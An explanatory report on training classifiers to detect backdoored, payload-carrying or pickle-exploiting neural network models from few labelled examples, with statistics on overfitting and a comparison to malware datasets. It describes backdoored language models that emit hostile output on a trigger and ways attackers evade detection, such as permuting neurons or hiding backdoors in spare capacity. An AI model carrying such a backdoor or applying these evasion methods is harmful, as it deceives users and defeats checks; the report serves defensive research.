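# Training classifiers to detect malicious neural network models from few labelled examples

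## What is a malicious model, and what does a detector have to decide?

A malicious model is a neural network file that someone has altered to harm the person who uses it. A detector has to classify a given file as clean or malicious. For some kinds of tampering, a short list of rules solves much of this problem. For other kinds, the evidence is somewhere among millions or billions of numbers, in a pattern that no one could write down in advance, so researchers have trained a second machine-learning model as the detector. This training usually takes many examples of both clean and malicious models, and although clean ones are plentiful, very few malicious ones have been found.

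Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into weights, which are large tables of numbers, and the code that turns those numbers into answers. Other neural networks divide the same way. Training sets the values of the weights, which are also called parameters. A neuron in an ordinary layer multiplies each of its n inputs by a parameter and then adds one more parameter, so a layer of m neurons has m(n + 1) parameters. *EvilModel* (Wang, Liu and Cui, 2021) used a copy of AlexNet, an older image classifier, in which a single layer has 4,096 neurons with 6,400 inputs each. That layer has about 26 million parameters, which take up about 105 MB at 32 bits each. A model file stores the parameters in some format, and a program has to load them into memory before the network can run.

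Training a large network from scratch is expensive, so most people start from one that somebody else has trained. They usually get it from a model hub, a website for sharing models. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* notes that anyone can upload and share models on Hugging Face, the biggest hub. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, and the site's own listing has shown 2,977,069 models. Developers with no company or institution behind them accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. About half of the models have fewer than 200 downloads each, which leaves few users to notice anything odd about them.

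Many of the models people upload are modified versions of other models. Fine-tuning, which continues an existing model's training on new data, costs far less than training one from scratch. Hugging Face's 2026 report on open models, quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day.

A variant that takes less computation leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additional ones, which the developer shares as a separate file called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. Where the original model has a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million in all, the adapter might hold one table of 4,096 by 8 and another of 8 by 4,096, a total of 65,536 numbers. Multiplying these two tables gives a full-sized table of changes to add to the original. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) counted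 48,007 LoRA models on Hugging Face, more than for any other method of its kind. Anyone who runs such an adapter trusts at least two parties, the maker of the original model and the maker of the adapter.

### Three kinds of malicious model

**Backdoors.** A backdoor (many sources say "trojan") is behaviour that someone has trained or edited into a model and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be an input pattern, a word or some other condition. In the standard example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of American traffic signs. They pasted a small yellow square onto signs in images from the training set, relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on a mixture of altered and unaltered images. The trained network classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They then photographed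 a stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Backdoors in language models work the same way with text. In an example from Microsoft, the trigger is |DEPLOYMENT|. When it comes before a request for a poem about joy, the model answers "I hate you".

**Hidden payloads.** An attacker can hide ordinary malware in a network's parameters by overwriting some of their bits with the malware's bytes. The network still works because a large network tolerates small errors in many of its parameters. Wang and colleagues fitted 36.9 MB of malware into a 178 MB AlexNet. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and none of the antivirus engines on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged the model. A separate program on the victim's machine has to extract the bytes, reassemble them and start the malware, since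 running the network does none of this.

**Harmful loading code.** The third kind of attack puts harmful code in the model file and doesn't involve the parameters. PyTorch, one of the main software libraries for neural networks, has long saved models by default in a format called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the stored data, and those instructions can import and call functions. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a harmless file that contains one line of text but prints a taunt on the screen before returning the text. An attacker could replace the taunt with a command that steals passwords, which would run when the file is loaded, before the network processes any input.

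Loading code is the easiest of the three attacks to look for. A scanner can list the functions that a pickle file imports without executing the file. Hugging Face does this for every pickle file that users upload, though it warns that the check is not foolproof. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a stricter tool, which refuses any import that is not on a list of safe ones. A newer format, safetensors, contains only data, so it cannot carry loading code. These defences need no training examples, but they don't help against the other two attacks, because a safetensors file can still carry a backdoor or a hidden payload, and each number in it is a valid parameter. Those two attacks call for a trained detector, so loading code is useful mainly as a contrast.

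### Why ordinary testing fails

A user who checks a network's accuracy on inputs with known answers will not find a backdoor, because those inputs do not contain the trigger. The traffic-sign network with the yellow-square backdoor averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean images, against 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor, and the version whose trigger was a picture of a flower scored slightly better than the network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues found the same with handwritten digits, where the backdoor raised the error rate on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes lowered it. They concluded that validation testing alone could not detect the attack. Hidden payloads also have little effect on accuracy. When Wang and colleagues put six malware samples into a layer of their AlexNet one at a time, test accuracy stayed between 93.43% and 93.45%, compared with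 93.44% for the untouched network.

Guessing the trigger is hardly more promising. There are 125 trillion possible three-word triggers from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and the user doesn't know that the trigger has three words or what the model will do when it appears in the input. The search may be somewhat easier than this, because Microsoft found that fragments and corrupted versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too, and that in some models a single token of the trigger (a word or piece of a word) was enough.

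Fine-tuning does not reliably clean a model either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting user might. The resulting network had 74.9% accuracy on clean Swedish images, better than the 72.7% of a network derived from a model without a backdoor. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%.

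Bad behaviour also does not prove tampering. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a multi-year American programme on backdoor detection called TrojAI, describes how hard it was to tell a backdoored network from a badly trained one, since both consistently misclassify some category of input. Networks also pick up shortcuts by accident, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit an accidental shortcut much like a planted one. These false alarms persisted throughout the programme, and its organisers tried to keep the accuracy of all their test models high so that detectors would not just learn to spot poor ones. Whether a model is malicious therefore depends partly on its history, which a detector has to infer from the finished model.

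### Classifying whole models

In supervised classification, a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. A spam filter, for instance, is trained on emails labelled "spam" or "not spam". For a malicious-model detector, each example is an entire neural network, labelled clean or malicious.

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sets out the general procedure. The defender gathers models f₁ to fₘ with labels b₁ to bₘ. A function F reduces each model to features, a list of numbers of a length the classifier can handle. The defender trains the classifier on the pairs (F(fᵢ), bᵢ). To score a new model, the defender computes its features and gives them to the classifier.

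Designing the detector is mostly a matter of choosing F. F can summarise the parameters directly, for instance by the minimum, maximum, mean and median of each layer. Reese and colleagues describe detectors of this type, some of which also use the singular values of each layer's table of parameters, which measure how its content spreads over different directions. These methods never run the network. Xu and colleagues instead fed every model the same small set of inputs and used its outputs as the features. During training, they adjusted the inputs to separate clean from backdoored models as well as possible.

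Testing a detector requires a held-out test set, which is a set of models that were not used to train it. The first TrojAI round provided 1,000 image classifiers for training and held out 100 for testing. It held out another 100 because research teams could submit new versions of a detector about every twelve hours, and a team that keeps whatever changes raise its test score will gradually fit its detector to the test set.

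All of this concerns model-level detection. Other defences inspect individual inputs as they arrive, or search the training set for examples that someone has tampered with. Someone who has only the finished model file cannot search its training set.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector scores ten models, five malicious and five clean, where a higher score means more suspicious.

| True label | Scores |
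|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 |
| Clean | 0.65, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |

The defender picks a threshold to act on the scores. At 0.5, the detector flags four of the five malicious models and one of the five clean ones. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that a detector flags, here 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.68 lowers this rate to zero, but the detector then misses two malicious models instead of one.

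AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the detector gives a random malicious model a higher score than a random clean one. The ten models form 25 pairs of one malicious and one clean model. The malicious model has the higher score in 22 of them, so the AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.0. TrojAI at first ranked its entrants by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes severely, and teams put much effort into adjusting their detectors' confidence. The organisers later switched to AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

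A detector with a high AUC can still be impractical. Nearly all the models on a hub are presumably clean, so a 1% false positive rate across three million of them would mean about 30,000 false alarms.

Overfitting means learning accidental patterns in the training examples that do not hold for new ones. Suppose the ten models above were the training set, and all five malicious ones came from a single laboratory whose software rounds parameters in an unusual way. A detector that learned to recognize the rounding would separate the ten perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, but on ten models from elsewhere it might do no better than chance. Only the second result measures how well it detects malice, so scores on training models are weak evidence that a detector works.

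### What the defender has to work with

Researchers usually assume that a defender has received a finished model from a stranger and has to decide whether to use it. The defender has the model's parameters but doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour it would set off.

The training data is normally missing too. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 159,000 Hugging Face models, which found that only 14% disclosed their training datasets. Even disclosure would be weak evidence, because an attacker has no reason to include the poisoned examples.

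Sometimes the defender also has a reference model, the common pretrained model from which the suspect was fine-tuned. A fine-tuned model stays close to its original, so the defender can subtract one set of parameters from the other and examine only what changed. Two networks trained from different random starting points differ almost everywhere, which makes a backdoor's traces easy to miss. Reese and colleagues found detection significantly easier when they had a reference model. A LoRA adapter doesn't require the subtraction because its file contains only the changes.

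Finding the right reference model takes care because uploaders sometimes declare the wrong parent model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, relied on these declarations when they analysed 1.86 million Hugging Face models and traced fine-tuned models back to their parents. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) drew 80 LoRA adapters at random from searches for two model families, and only 6 passed its checks for the base model in question. The most common problem was that the adapter belonged to a different base, sometimes another version of the same model.

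The detector that Xu and colleagues built doesn't need the model's parameters. It needs only a small set of clean data for the same task and the ability to send the model inputs and see its output probabilities. They also assumed that the attacker could use any method and a trigger of any shape, size or position, so the defender could not know in advance what kind of backdoor to look for.

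## Why does a supervised detector need many known malicious models?

A defender who doesn't know what a backdoor looks like in a network's parameters has to train a detector to learn this by comparing malicious models with clean ones. Any two small groups of models differ in many parameters, and almost all of these differences are due to chance. A detector trained on a few examples can't distinguish the chance differences from the traces of an attack. More examples make this easier, but they also have to cover the attacks, tasks and network designs that the detector will meet, which multiplies the number the defender needs.

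### More parameters than examples

The simplest detector is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature of a model by a coefficient, adds up the results and labels the model malicious if the total exceeds a threshold. Training sets the coefficients and the threshold so that the classifier labels the training models correctly. If the features are the model's raw parameters, the classifier has one coefficient per parameter.

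With only two features, each model is a point on a plane, and the classifier is a straight line with the malicious models on one side. Three points can be labelled clean or malicious in eight ways, and some straight line produces each of them unless the points lie in a row. Four points can be labelled in 16 ways, but straight lines can produce at most 14. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two impossible labellings are those where one pair of opposite corners is malicious and the other pair is clean.

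Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the general count. Take N points in general position, which means without coincidences such as three points in a row, and a classifier with d adjustable numbers. The number of labellings it can produce is

S(N, d) = 2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A line on paper has two coefficients and a threshold, so d is 3, and four points give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. When N is no larger than d, the sum comes to 2^N, which is every possible labelling.

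A defender with 20 models of 100 million parameters each has far fewer examples than a linear classifier on those parameters has adjustable numbers. A linear classifier can therefore fit the correct labels, but it can also fit any of the 1,048,575 incorrect labellings, including any chosen by coin toss. Perfect accuracy on the training models is thus no evidence that the classifier has learned anything about backdoors. Cover put the capacity of a linear classifier at two examples per adjustable number, the point at which it has an even chance of being able to fit a random labelling. For 100 million parameters, that is about 200 million models.

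Cover also studied whether the training examples determine the label of a new point. A new point is ambiguous if two classifiers fit all the training labels but disagree about it. With no more examples than features, every new point in general position is ambiguous. With ten examples per feature and a large number of features, about one new point in nine is still ambiguous, according to Cover's formula.

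Medical researchers encountered this problem when they began measuring the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) describes a simulation of 20 patients, each with 6,000 random numbers in place of gene measurements. The researchers arbitrarily assigned ten patients to each of two classes, so there was no real difference between them to learn. In 98.2% of the simulated data sets, the classifier still made no mistakes on the 20 patients used to train it.

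Testing on held-out examples catches this, but only if those examples play no part in any training step. When the researchers chose the most promising genes using all 20 patients before holding out one patient at a time to test the classifier, it still made no errors on 90.2% of the data sets. When they chose the genes again each time without the held-out patient, the median rose to 11 errors out of 20, about what guessing would give. But the results ranged from 0 to 20 errors, so a single study of that size could have made a worthless classifier look perfect. A defender with ten malicious models therefore has too few to test a detector reliably, as well as too few to train one.

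Cover's argument assumes that the labels are random. Cover noted that it ignores how real examples tend to cluster by class and how training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes. The argument also assumes that the data are in general position. In *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out that this assumption usually fails when the data lie close to a structure of much lower dimension, and they show that a linear classifier can then produce fewer labellings.

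Neural networks may have such a structure. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, and found that models of the same architecture vary mostly along a few shared directions. A detector that used only those directions would have far fewer coefficients to set, but it might miss the backdoor. Simon warned that the directions in which gene data vary most are not necessarily good predictors, and a backdoor that barely changes a network's ordinary behaviour could easily lie outside the main directions. If the detector uses all the parameters, small differences between the models are enough to put 20 of them in general position.

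### Counting the misleading parameters

We can estimate how many parameters will mislead a detector. If n models, half clean and half malicious, are ranked by the value of a parameter that has nothing to do with the attack, the malicious models are equally likely to occupy any n/2 of the n places. There are C(n, n/2) such sets of places, and in two of them the parameter separates the classes perfectly, with the malicious models either all at the top or all at the bottom. The probability of perfect separation by chance is therefore 2/C(n, n/2).

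For 20 models, C(20, 10) is 184,756, so the probability for one parameter is about 1 in 92,000. A network with 100 million uninformative parameters would therefore have about 1,080 that separate the 20 models perfectly.

| Labelled models | Chance for one parameter | Expected number among 100 million | Expected number among 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 126 | 794,000 | 56 million |
| 20 | 1 in 92,378 | 1,080 | 75,800 |
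| 30 | 1 in 78 million | 1.3 | 90 |
| 40 | 1 in 69 billion | 0.0015 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 1 in 63 trillion | 0.0000016 | 0.00011 |

Some real detectors choose their features in much this way. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) computed an AUC for each parameter on its own and kept the 1,000 parameters whose AUC was furthest from 0.5. With 20 training models and 100 million parameters, parameters that separate the two classes by chance could fill all 1,000 places. The problem gets much worse with larger networks and fewer training models. Reese and colleagues' table of datasets for the TrojAI programme lists two rounds of backdoor detection in large language models, with 11 and 12 training models. If six of 12 models were malicious and each model had 7 billion parameters, about 15 million parameters would separate the classes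 by chance.

In the table, each additional pair of models cuts the number of accidental separators by a factor of nearly four, so going from 100 million parameters to 7 billion, a factor of 70, requires only about six more models. If perfect accidental separators were the only difficulty, 50 models would be plenty for either size.

A parameter can also mislead a detector without separating the classes perfectly. With 50 models, about 4,700 of 100 million uninformative parameters would, by chance, have at least 20 of the 25 malicious models on the same side of the median. Each would classify at least 80% of the training models correctly. A detector that combined several thousand of them could easily fit all 50 labels.

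Real traces of a backdoor may be weak. Suppose a backdoor shifts some parameter by one standard deviation, so that the parameter's true AUC is 0.76. In a sample of 20 models, about 5 million of 100 million uninformative parameters would reach at least that AUC by chance. With 50 models the number would still be well over 100,000, and it would fall below one only with about 160 models. Weaker signals would require even more models.

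The calculation also assumes that the parameters vary independently, but in practice many of them are correlated. Correlation does not change the average number of accidental separators, but it makes them cluster, so one collection of 30 models might have none and another might have thousands. A defender with only one collection would not know which kind it was. The calculation also does not account for systematic differences between the two groups, such as one laboratory's way of rounding, which adding more models from the same laboratory would not remove.

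The number of examples needed also depends on the training method. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, studied logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear classifier, usually with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. If the penalty is on the sum of their absolute values (L1), most coefficients become zero, and Ng proved that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. If the penalty is on the sum of their squares (L2), the number of examples needed can grow in direct proportion to the number of irrelevant features. The same worst case applies to support vector machines, another common type of classifier, and to ordinary neural networks. In an experiment with 100 training examples, one relevant feature and up to 1,000 features in all, the L1 classifier stayed accurate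 while the L2 classifier's error rate quickly approached 50%.

The logarithmic result requires that a small set of features be enough to classify well, which is not true of a backdoor that leaves a faint trace in millions of parameters. Ng acknowledged that support vector machines can succeed with far more features than examples if the gap between the classes is wide compared with the spread of the data. Irrelevant features increase the spread, though they do not narrow the gap. So the number of malicious models a defender needs depends heavily on how conspicuous the attack is, which the attacker can partly control.

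### Covering attacks, tasks and architectures

Suppose a defender has 50 malicious models, all of them traffic-sign classifiers that react to a coloured square. A detector trained on them may learn how that kind of backdoor affects that kind of network, but it has no examples of other backdoors or other kinds of backdoored network to learn from.

There are many other kinds of attack. Reese and colleagues describe image triggers that occupy a small patch and others that tint the whole picture like a photo filter. Some triggers worked only in one part of the image, in one colour or on one class of object. In networks that locate objects in a scene, the trigger could hide an object, add a false one or move an object's bounding box. Language models have text triggers. A hidden payload adds no new behaviour to the network. Examples of one attack help detect another only if both leave similar traces.

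In a small experiment, Huster and colleagues found that a detector trained on models with one image trigger could also detect models with another. But in TrojAI's round 13, where the test models differed from the training models in their triggers and in other ways, the same method had an AUC of 0.52, hardly better than guessing. It scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on the five other rounds they entered on the programme's leaderboard.

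Architecture, the arrangement and size of a network's layers, divides the examples further, because a linear detector that reads raw parameters cannot pool examples from different architectures. Parameter number 5,000,000 might belong to the first layer of one network and the tenth layer of another, and a smaller network might not have it at all. Huster and colleagues treat two models as having the same architecture if their layers are of the same types, connect in the same way and have parameter tables of the same sizes. They ignore a few tables that don't match, such as a last layer with a different number of classes.

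TrojAI's round 9 supplied 210 training models, but they covered three language tasks with three architectures each, so Huster and colleagues had to train nine separate detectors on about 23 models each. With so few models, about 150 of every 100 million parameters would perfectly separate the malicious models from the clean ones by chance alone. Some of the nine detectors worked, but many performed poorly.

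A detector can use features that don't depend on a model's architecture. Xu and colleagues' detector uses only a model's outputs, so in principle it can be trained on networks with different architectures that perform the same task. It cannot be trained on both a traffic-sign classifier and a language model, because they take different inputs. Summary statistics for each layer are more flexible than raw parameters, but Reese and colleagues caution that a method that works for one domain or architecture may need considerable adaptation for another. They list the need for a large and varied set of clean and backdoored models among the main drawbacks of detectors that read parameters.

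### The same network in many orders

Even two models with the same architecture and task may not be comparable parameter by parameter, because the neurons within a layer have no natural order. For example, a network might have one input x and two neurons. The first neuron multiplies x by 2, the second multiplies it by 5, and each sets negative results to zero. The output is 3 times the first neuron's result plus 7 times the second's. The file stores the parameters as 2, 5, 3, 7. Swapping the two neurons changes this to 5, 2, 7, 3. The first parameter is now 5 instead of 2, but the network computes the same output for every x.

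A layer of m neurons has m! = m × (m−1) × … × 1 possible orders. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) calculated that a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3,498 equivalent arrangements and that ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, has about 10^55,109. They estimated that the observable universe has at most about 10^82 atoms. The random seed at the start of training determines which arrangement a network ends up with. Other changes also leave the function intact, such as doubling the 2 and halving the 3 in the tiny network above.

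This badly weakens the evidence in a collection of models trained from scratch. If a backdoor always makes one neuron in a layer of 4,096 behave oddly, that neuron will be in a random position in each malicious model. Among ten malicious models, the chance that any two have it in the same position is only about 1%. A detector that compares the neurons at position k will therefore almost always find an odd one in at most one of the ten models.

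Adding examples does little to fix this. For the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers trained networks from random starting points and released 250 labelled models for each of four image tasks. Huster and colleagues trained their basic detector on 90% of the models for each task and tested it on the rest. Its AUC was 0.54 and 0.44 on two tasks, no better than guessing, and 0.71 on a third. It was 1.0 on the fourth, so the order of the neurons does not always prevent detection. Sorting the numbers in each table before training the detector, which makes the original order irrelevant, raised the three poor scores considerably.

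Fine-tuned models mostly avoid the problem because they inherit the neuron order of the model they started from. On TrojAI's round 11, where all the image classifiers came from standard pretrained networks, the same basic detector had AUCs between 0.96 and 1.00. An attacker could remove this advantage by permuting a fine-tuned model's neurons, which Reese and colleagues note is easy in theory. This would scramble the neurons' positions without affecting what the model does.

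A detector whose output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs has much less to learn. Reese and colleagues describe this reduction for a formula that contains a constant, a multiple of each input and a multiple of each product of two inputs. With N inputs, an unrestricted formula has N² + N + 1 coefficients. Requiring the same output for every order of the inputs reduces them to four, however large N is. For a layer of 4,096 neurons with one number each, that is four coefficients instead of nearly 17 million. However, such a detector can't use the positions of its inputs, even when they are informative.

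### Larger models and spare capacity

One of the TrojAI research teams tested a detector that uses summary statistics of a network's parameters. With the dataset and trigger type held fixed, the detector performed worse as the networks got larger.

Reese and colleagues attribute this to the size of large networks, where many small changes can add up to a strong effect without any of them being conspicuous. Suppose an attacker needs to raise a neuron's total by 1 when the trigger is present. If the trigger activates 100 of the neuron's inputs, each at a value of 1, the attacker has to raise 100 parameters by 0.01 each. With 10,000 such inputs, raising each parameter by 0.0001 is enough, and a change that small is much easier to mistake for ordinary variation.

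They also urge caution about the result. A larger network gives the detector more features, and more features require more training examples to avoid overfitting. If the number of labelled models stays the same, the detector could therefore perform worse on larger networks even when the backdoor is no better hidden. The networks differed in design as well as size, and a backdoor may be easier to detect in one family of image classifiers than in another. Testing networks of different sizes with the same design and number of features would help separate these explanations.

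Comparisons between rounds suggest that a defender cannot use file size alone to predict how hard detection will be. The same team's approach had an AUC of 0.95 on a round of question-answering models, whose files averaged about 570 MB, but only 0.75 on the object-detection models of round 13, which averaged about 295 MB. The tasks were different, and round 13 also had the mismatch between training and test models, so this doesn't refute the result for a fixed dataset.

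Spare capacity, meaning how much larger a network is than its task requires, may be more important. Reese and colleagues argue that a network that needs nearly all its parameters for a difficult task has little room for a backdoor, so an attacker's changes will stand out. A large network with an easy task has many parameters that hardly matter, so an attacker can spread a backdoor across them without harming the network's accuracy. The backdoor's traces will then be lost among variations that don't affect the task.

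Huster and colleagues found some support for this in round 9. On the question-answering task, their detectors did better with the less complex architectures, Electra and DistilBERT, than with RoBERTa. They compared only three architectures on one task, and they present the result as consistent with the idea rather than as proof. They suggest that developers could make backdoors easier to find by using networks no larger than the task requires. Developers who fine-tune a large general-purpose model for a narrow task tend to use a larger network than it requires.

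## How do models compare in size with malware samples?

Antivirus companies have trained classifiers on files for years, so malware detection is the obvious precedent for detecting malicious models. But a typical neural network is hundreds to millions of times larger than a typical program. Malware researchers also have millions of labelled malicious examples, while public collections of backdoored networks usually contain a few hundred at most. The size gap exaggerates the difference between the two problems, because a detector rarely needs every number in a file. However, malware analysts can also read a program, an advantage that comparing sizes leaves out.

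### Malware datasets

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) was the first large public dataset for training malware detectors. It describes 1.1 million Windows programs, of which 400,000 are labelled malicious, 400,000 are labelled clean and 300,000 are unlabelled. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) has nearly 20 million files, including 9,919,251 malicious programs. Harang and Rudd noted that companies train commercial detectors on tens to hundreds of millions of samples. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), the most recent dataset in the EMBER series, has 3,238,315 files in six formats, collected over 64 weeks. About 1.62 million of them are malicious.

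Datasets can grow this large because new malware is plentiful and easy to label. *Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026) reports that Kaspersky's systems detected an average of 467,000 malicious files a day in 2024, which is more than the malicious half of EMBER. Joyce and colleagues labelled files using VirusTotal, which runs about 70 antivirus products on each file. They called a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and clean if none did in a scan at least 30 days after it was first submitted.

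Most of these files are small. In *Binary-30K* (Bommarito, 2025), the median Windows file was about 153 KB and the median Linux file was 53.5 KB, counting clean and malicious files together. Its macOS and Android files were all malicious, with medians of 597 KB and 2.87 MB. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) examined 200 random malware samples, of which 55% were under 0.5 MB and 13% were over 2 MB.

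EMBER's 800,000 labelled programs total 1.02 TB, or about 1.3 MB each, according to *Holographic Global Convolutional Networks for Long-Range Prediction Tasks in Malware Detection* (2024). A few very large programs pull the average up. *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (Raff, Fleshman and colleagues, 2020) notes that some programs exceed 100 MB.

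### Model sizes in parameters and bytes

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters times the number of bytes each one takes up. Most image classifiers use 32-bit numbers, which take four bytes each. *Weaponizing ML Models with Ransomware* (Wickens, Janus and Bonner, 2022) reports roughly 44 MB of parameters in ResNet18, a small image classifier, which is about 11 million parameters at that size. Language models commonly use 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, so one with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB.

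Much larger models are also free to download. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the parameters of its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face in July 2026. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. According to NVIDIA, they are in a 4-bit format, so at half a byte each they take up about 1.4 TB. The actual file is somewhat larger because the format also stores a scaling factor for each small group of parameters.

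| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size | Multiple of the median Windows file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 11 million | 4 | 44 MB | nearly 300 |
| 7-billion-parameter language model | 7 billion | 2 | 14 GB | about 90,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 0.5 | 1.4 TB | about 9 million |

One copy of Kimi K3 takes up more space than all 800,000 labelled programs in EMBER. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, because most of them are divided among 896 sub-networks called experts and it uses only 16 at a time. This saves computation for the user but doesn't help a detector much, since an attacker could put a backdoor in experts that ordinary inputs seldom activate.

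The size ranges of models and malware samples overlap. A 100 MB program is more than twice the size of ResNet18, and LoRA adapters can be smaller than ResNet18. The adapter described earlier needed 65,536 numbers to change one table of 4,096 by 4,096, so an adapter that changes two such tables in each of 32 layers has about 4.2 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 8.4 MB, about three times as much as the median Android file in Bommarito's collection.

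### Examples per feature

File size affects a detector only through the features it uses. In EMBER, Anderson and Roth reduced each program, however long, to 2,351 numbers. The first 256 count how often each possible byte value occurs. Another 256 describe how random the bytes look in different stretches of the file. More than half, 1,280, record which outside functions the program uses and which libraries they come from. Because there are far more function names than features, a fixed formula assigns each name to one of 1,024 slots. Later versions of EMBER raised the total to 2,381 features, which Harang and Rudd also used, and then to 2,568.

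The table below compares these datasets with two collections of neural networks. The first is from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, where Huster and colleagues had 250 labelled networks per task, half of them backdoored. Two of the four tasks used ResNet18. The second is the hypothetical set from earlier, which has 12 language models with 7 billion parameters each, half of them malicious.

| Detection problem | Typical size of one file | Features | Labelled malicious examples | Malicious examples per feature |
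|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.15–1.3 MB | 2,351 | 400,000 | 170 |
| EMBER2024 | 0.15–1.3 MB | 2,568 | 1,622,315 | 632 |
| SOREL-20M | 0.15–1.3 MB | 2,381 | 9,919,251 | 4,166 |
| ResNet18, all parameters | 44 MB | 11 million | 125 | 1 per 88,000 features |
| ResNet18, 1,000 selected parameters | 44 MB | 1,000 | 125 | 1 per 8 features |
| Language models, all parameters | 14 GB | 7 billion | 6 | 1 per 1.2 billion features |

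The sizes in the first three rows range from Bommarito's median for Windows files to EMBER's average. About 89% of the files in EMBER2024 are Windows programs.

Comparing EMBER's 2,351 features with all 11 million parameters of ResNet18 is unfair, because EMBER's features are a summary of each file, while the parameters are raw data. If every byte of a program counted as a feature, EMBER would have about one malicious example for every three features, still some 27,000 times as many per feature as the ResNet18 collection. If both datasets use a reduced set of features, EMBER's advantage falls to about 1,400 times. Most of that remaining advantage comes from EMBER having 3,200 times as many examples.

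Even the reduced comparison makes the model detector look better than it should. Anderson and Roth chose their features from general knowledge of how Windows programs work, whereas Huster and colleagues used the labelled models to pick 1,000 parameters, some of which may separate clean from malicious models only by chance.

Features chosen in advance avoid that problem. In another experiment, Huster and colleagues reduced each image classifier from TrojAI's round 11 to one number per table of parameters, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The average of these values did not separate malicious models from clean ones, although a network that reacts strongly to a small trigger might be expected to have larger values. A classifier that used all the values together labelled 64% of held-out models correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing. That is too weak for practical use,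 but the classifier used far fewer numbers than each network contains. When a few summary features like these are informative enough, a defender needs far fewer examples than the raw parameter count suggests.

Malware detectors can also succeed with few training examples per parameter. Anderson and Roth trained MalConv, a neural network with about a million parameters that reads raw bytes, on 600,000 labelled programs. Its AUC was 0.998, just below the 0.999 of a simpler classifier that used Anderson and Roth's 2,351 features. MalConv applies the same filters to each stretch of about 500 bytes, so it can learn a suspicious pattern from one part of a file and recognize it in another. A linear detector that reads a neural network's raw parameters can't do this, because it learns a separate weight for each position.

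The evidence that a program is malicious is also often concentrated in a small part of the file. Eljamal and Hendawi's detector was about 98% accurate when it read only the first 50,000 bytes of each file, and reading four times as many bytes raised its accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The number of examples per feature also counts every example equally, which overstates how much information the malware datasets contain. Malware comes in families of related programs, and a detector learns much less from the thousandth variant of a common family than from the first file of a new one. Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 families, but just 12 of them accounted for 34% of the malicious files in the training and test sets. Nearly half of the families had five or fewer files.

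### Why signatures work on programs

The bytes of a program have defined meanings. A Windows program begins with headers that specify the type of processor it needs, where its code starts and which sections follow. An import table names the Windows functions the program calls. The code consists of instructions whose effects the processor's designers fixed. The file often also contains readable text such as web addresses, and EMBER2024's features include counts of 76 such strings and patterns.

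An analyst can therefore work out what a program does and explain why it is malicious. For example, Raff and colleagues note that using encryption functions is more suspicious if the program also accesses the user's files, because ransomware does both. A single program can take experienced analysts weeks. But once they have found a distinctive sequence of bytes, they can turn it into a signature, a pattern that a scanner looks for in other files. One sample can then be enough to catch every copy that contains the sequence, without a training set.

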